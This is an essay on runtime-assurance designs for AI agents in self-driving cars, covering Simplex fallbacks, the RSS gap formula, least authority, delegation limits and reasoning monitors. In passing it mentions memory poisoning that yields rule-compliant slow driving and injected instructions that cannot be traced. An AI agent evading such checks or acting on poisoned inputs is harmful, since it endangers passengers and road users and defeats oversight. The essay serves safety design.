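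The module has to switch early because a car can't stop instantly. Suppose a car doing 50 km/h needs 13.8 metres to stop and the module can switch once every 0.1 seconds, in which time the car travels 1.4 metres. If the car is 14.6 metres from a stationary obstacle, the module has to switch then, because one more step would leave the car 13.2 metres away, with too little room to stop.

Boeing's 777 is a real example. Boeing decided against separately developed versions of the plane's software, but it still provided two controllers, a sophisticated one for normal use and a backup based on the control laws of the older 747. Sha notes that the normal controller should keep the plane within the conditions the backup can handle.

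A car's baseline controller may itself be too complex to verify. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, avoid the need to verify it by checking its plans while the system runs:

1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The baseline controller extends the command into a full sequence that ends somewhere safe, for example by steering to the roadside and stopping.
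3. The decision module checks the whole sequence. If it is safe, the module stores it and the car carries out the first command.
4. If the sequence is unsafe or late, the car carries out the next command from the last stored sequence.

The car therefore always has a checked way to reach safety, even if both controllers fail. Mehmood and colleagues prove this, and also that the advanced controller keeps full control if all the parts work well. The second guarantee matters because a module that rejected every command would meet the first. In their simulation, neural networks flying a group of F-16s caused a collision without the architecture, but kept 15 aircraft at least 1,500 feet apart with it.

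The proof depends on an accurate model of how the system can behave, which is easier to build for aircraft that all run the same software than for a street with pedestrians.

### The aviation standard

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) sets requirements for runtime assurance, mainly for unmanned aircraft. Exactly one component may supply the output at any time. Designers must measure every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery and prevent harmful jolts when control switches. The standard also advises them to set an acceptable false alarm rate.

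The most demanding rule is that the system may operate only where a monitor can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function can deal with it. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who helped revise that standard, write that designers must fill any gap in this coverage or forbid operation there. In a car, for example, a monitor that measures the distance to other vehicles would not detect that the system had misread a police officer's gesture.

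One of the standard's examples is a system on US Air Force F-16s that prevents crashes into the ground. The unverified component is the pilot. The system takes control when impact is imminent and returns it once the plane is heading clear of the terrain. It doesn't check whether the pilot is flying to the right place.

### A safety envelope for following another car

A decision module needs a boundary that it can calculate. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua propose one, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They work at Mobileye, which sells driver assistance systems. ROSE-Drive's handover checks use the RSS formula for the minimum gap between two cars. The formula assumes that the front car brakes at up to b₂, and that the rear car accelerates at up to a during its response time and then brakes at b₁ or harder.

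Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to help set the values. With illustrative values of a = 2, b₁ = 4 and b₂ = 8 metres per second squared, the minimum gaps are:

| Speed of both cars | Response time 0.5 s | Response time 1.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 23 m | 47 m |
| 100 km/h | 69 m | 114 m |

If a car can't brake until an agent has answered, and the answer takes a second, it needs 45 metres more at 100 km/h.

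When the gap is too small, the car must brake at b₁ or harder after its response time, and a stopped car must not start. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following these rules never hits the car in front, provided the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than b₂. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) applies formal verification to the model, including when two cars drive towards each other.

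The proof holds only if its assumptions do. A high b₂ covers more emergencies but makes the car drive more cautiously. If b₂ is infinite, the car must treat every moving vehicle ahead as stationary, which raises the gap from 69 to 118 metres at 100 km/h. The formula also needs correct speeds and distances, and it can't stop someone else from hitting the car.

### What developers say they use

Some companies describe similar arrangements in their products. In *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, a post on NVIDIA's blog, Kani writes that the Mercedes-Benz CLA pairs an end-to-end driving model with a parallel "classical safety stack". NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* says the company's Alpamayo driving model works with independent safety checks. Torc, which develops self-driving lorries, says fixed, rule-based guardrails support its learned software.

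These are developers' accounts, and none reports what share of bad plans the checks catch or how often they interfere with good ones. The CLA was Euro NCAP's best performer of 2025, but that rating covers crash protection and driver assistance and doesn't show how much the second stack contributes.

### Safe without the agent, and with limited authority

The first rule is that the base stack must be safe when the agent is absent, late or switched off. Simplex depends on such a fallback. DRIFT drove almost as well in simulation with its language model off, which suggests that a capable fallback is feasible. Foo's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* summarises an earlier paper by Sha in which dividing a development budget among diverse versions could raise or lower reliability, and a simple, reliable core mattered more than the amount of diversity.

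The 777 suggests a stricter version of the rule, in which the agent must also keep the car in situations that the base stack can handle. If an agent takes the car into the oncoming lane to get round a crash and then loses its connection, a base stack that drives safely in the car's own lane may have no way to finish the manoeuvre. Even the stricter rule doesn't prevent harm that the agent causes while it is working normally.

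An agent should also have only the authority its task requires. Eslami and Yu, in *Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles*, pair this rule with trust boundaries, which state the inputs each component may rely on. Support for least authority comes mostly from reasoning and from proofs about narrow contracts, such as one that only lowers a speed limit. A design that follows the rule on paper can still break it in practice. The remote employee who answered "No" about the school bus could only inform the car, but the answer let it proceed. Engineers therefore have to grade authority by what the car does with an output, regardless of how the output is labeled.

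### One owner, a time limit and a checked handover

Only one component at a time should control each channel, such as steering or speed. ASTM's requirement for a single source of output supports this, as does the conflict between Uber's and Volvo's brake commands. If recommendations from several monitors conflict, the standard requires an arbitrator to choose between them.

Giving each channel a single owner doesn't ensure that the channels work together. Suppose one component sets the steering for a bend with a 50-metre radius, based on a speed of 40 km/h, while another sets the speed to 70 km/h. The sideways acceleration rises from 2.5 to 7.6 metres per second squared, and the tyres may lose their grip on a wet road. A final check has to test the steering and speed commands together.

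Requests to an agent need a deadline and its advice needs an expiry time, though neither limit helps when the advice is recent and wrong. The deadline is well supported. Mehmood and colleagues recommend a cap on computing time, and their safety proof holds even if every new plan arrives too late, because the car already has a checked sequence to follow. Expiry times depend more on judgement. A report of a closed lane may stay useful for hours, but a police officer's gesture may be out of date after a second.

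Before a component takes control, it should pass a readiness check. ROSE-Drive had four collisions without such checks and none with them, which is encouraging, though the sample is small. ASTM also recommends preventing rapid switching back and forth. In the following-distance example, the fallback could take over when the gap drops below 69 metres and give control back only above 80 metres. A readiness check still tests only the conditions its designers thought of.

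### Further delegation and independent inputs

An agent should pass its task to another agent or outside service only if its instructions set limits on delegation. These limits could cover which components it may call, how many further delegations are allowed and how much time remains. If an interpreter has one second and calls a map service that takes 0.6 seconds, everything else has to fit into the remaining 0.4. A sub-agent should also never receive more authority than the agent that called it. *Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles* warns that one component can gain another's powers through inherited permissions and temporary capabilities.

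The support for this rule is mostly argument. Studies of office agents show that a main agent often passes on a sub-agent's mistake, but they don't test delegation limits in a car. A supplier's remote service might call other services without the carmaker's knowledge, and software in the car can't prevent that.

The checker and the component it checks should use different inputs. Decades of work on common-cause failures support this, and ASTM's standard suggests monitors with dissimilar methods and inputs. How much different inputs help is harder to know. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want at least two independent sensing subsystems to detect each object, and aim for one death per billion hours of driving with only about 100,000 hours of recorded test data. If each subsystem makes a dangerous mistake once in 30,000 hours and the mistakes are independent, both will fail together about once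 in a billion hours. But if a tenth of one subsystem's mistakes coincide with the other's, they will fail together once in 300,000 hours. Heavy spray could easily cause that much overlap between a camera and a lidar.

### Records and a limit on requests for help

Every output should carry a record of which component produced it and from what inputs. Without this, according to *Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles*, an attacker could introduce an instruction that investigators can't trace or that appears to come from another agent. The safety check wouldn't detect this because it tests only the final plan. Experiments on general agent systems support recording inputs as well as outputs, since investigators found faulty steps more often with complete records. However, a log doesn't prevent the first accident, and an output can be false even when its source is recorded accurately.

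Requests for help also need a limit, based on how many the helpers can answer. San Francisco's power cut is strong evidence for this rule, although it is only one event. A queue can make answers worse as well as late. Eslami and Yu describe overloaded people giving rushed or inconsistent replies that an agent then treats as reliable.

A limit on requests for human help could work at two levels. Each car would wait a set time between non-urgent requests, and once the fleet's queue exceeded a threshold, cars would use a fallback instead of joining it. Cars blocking an ambulance would go to the front of the queue. But some cars that need help would not get it, and if every car used the same fallback, the fleet could still block the streets.

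### When caution is dangerous

Letting an agent do anything that makes driving more cautious is appealing because several such agents could be combined without an orchestrator to settle disagreements. In RSS, each nearby vehicle on a single lane sets an upper limit on the car's acceleration, and choosing the lowest satisfies all of them. Limits set by cautious agents could be combined in the same way.

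This works only while the rules don't conflict. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider a rule that would make a car speed up when another approached fast from behind. That rule could require the car to accelerate when it also had to brake for the car in front. They leave the rule out of their model, but a real car can still face this problem.

Suppose a 5-metre car is driving over a level crossing with an 8-metre danger zone at 30 km/h, and a sub-agent wrongly reports an obstacle. The car needs 5 metres to stop. If it starts braking when its front is anywhere between 5 metres before the zone and the zone's far edge, it stops with part of its body in the zone. The car should therefore obey a stop request if it can stop before the crossing, and otherwise keep going until it is clear, unless its own sensors confirm an obstacle. The black-box version of Simplex could reject the stop, but only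 if its model treats the track as an unsafe place to stop.

**Braking before a close follower.** A car is doing 100 km/h with another car 15 metres behind at the same speed. It brakes at 7 metres per second squared, and the driver behind brakes equally hard one second later. The cars collide 2.6 seconds after the front car starts braking, at a speed difference of 25 km/h. RSS would make the rear driver responsible, but the passengers in the front car would still be hurt. If the front car instead brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared and the follower brakes at 3 after the same delay, the gap shrinks by only 1.5 metres.

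A limit on braking prevents most of this harm, but it also weakens the response when the sub-agent correctly reports a child in the road. The car could brake gently when only the sub-agent reports a hazard, and harder once an independent sensor confirms it.

**A shared fault can stop a whole fleet at once.** Suppose each of 3,000 cars makes a needless stop once in 10,000 hours. If the stops are independent, one car somewhere in the fleet stops about every three hours. If a shared fault causes them, all 3,000 stop together about once every 14 months. Each car's average rate is the same in both cases, so tests of individual cars would not reveal the difference. Releasing model updates to a few cars at a time and using a monitor to compare stops across the fleet would help.

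"More cautious" is therefore too vague to limit the agent's authority. A carmaker could let the agent lower the speed gently, increase the following distance, or delay entry to a junction or crossing, and limit how often and for how long it does so. A stop in a live lane needs the same checks as any other manoeuvre.

### Should the final check be an agent?

A fixed check's great advantage is that engineers can prove what it does. It can run on time in every cycle, and it stays the same when a supplier updates the agent. But Simplex tests only whether the vehicle can recover, and adding collision and traffic rules does little to check whether the vehicle is doing what the passengers want. In Eslami and Yu's work, a poisoned memory produced slow driving that passed every rule.

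A reasoning monitor could catch such a plan by comparing it with the passenger's original request. It could also handle unusual scenes that no rule covers.

The monitor could be wrong for the same reasons as the agent it checks. Nagarajan and colleagues say that the components that bound a function need the assurance level the function requires. A language model can't currently meet the highest automotive level, so it would need its own check, and a second language model added to check the first would need one too. Speed is also a concern, since AutoAgent0's recovery requests took a median of about four seconds.

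The best arrangement seems to be a reasoning monitor that feeds into a fixed final check but can't overrule it, which Eslami and Yu accept as an option. The monitor could question a goal or request a new plan or one of the limited cautious actions. It would be most useful for problems that develop over minutes, such as a false memory or a strange route. Needless objections would still count against it, and the same three hard cases apply to the cautious actions it requests.

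This arrangement doesn't solve the red light at the road works, where the fixed check still depends on how the interpreter reads the gesture.

### The officer under the full set of rules

The car is waiting at the red light, and the officer waves. The carmaker has applied all nine rules:

| Rule | At the junction |
|---|---|
| Safe without the agent | The car waits at the line. After a set time, it asks for help or pulls over if it can. |
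| Least authority | The interpreter may propose a release for one lane at one junction. It can't steer or set the speed. |
| One owner per channel | A crossing skill controls the speed, and the planner keeps the steering. |
| Deadline and expiry | The car may start only if the image is less than a second old. The expiry doesn't stop it halfway across. |
| Checked handover | The planner takes back the speed after the junction, once it has a valid plan for the road ahead. |
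| Limited delegation | The interpreter may consult one listed map service and may not pass the gesture to another model. |
| Diverse inputs | A second source must support the release, such as radar showing that the car ahead in the same lane has just crossed. |
| Logs | The record links the release to the image, the model version and the second source. |
| Limit on help requests | If the remote queue is too long, the car doesn't join it. It pulls over if it can, or stays at the line. |

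Suppose the interpreter correctly reads 95% of the waves meant for the car and 95% of those meant for the next lane, and every mistake confuses one kind with the other. The second source supports 70% of correct releases and 10% of wrong ones, independently of the interpreter's mistakes. When the officer waves the car through 100 times, the car moves about 67 times instead of 95. When the officer waves the next lane through 100 times, the car wrongly moves 0.5 times on average instead of 5. The second source therefore prevents 90% of wrong releases, but it makes the car wait about 28 more times per 100 when it could have gone.

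These invented figures depend heavily on how often the second source supports a wrong release. The car ahead may have crossed just before the officer changed the signal, so its movement would support a release that no longer applies. If the second source supports 60% of wrong releases, the automated car wrongly enters 3 times out of 100.

The van hidden behind a lorry remains a problem after a wrong release. RSS has a rule about taking care where visibility is limited, so the safety check could make the car creep out at 10 km/h until it has a clear view. With a half-second response, the car could stop within about two metres at that speed, compared with nine at 30 km/h. The shorter stop gives the van's driver more chance to avoid the car, but the front of the car may already be in the van's path.
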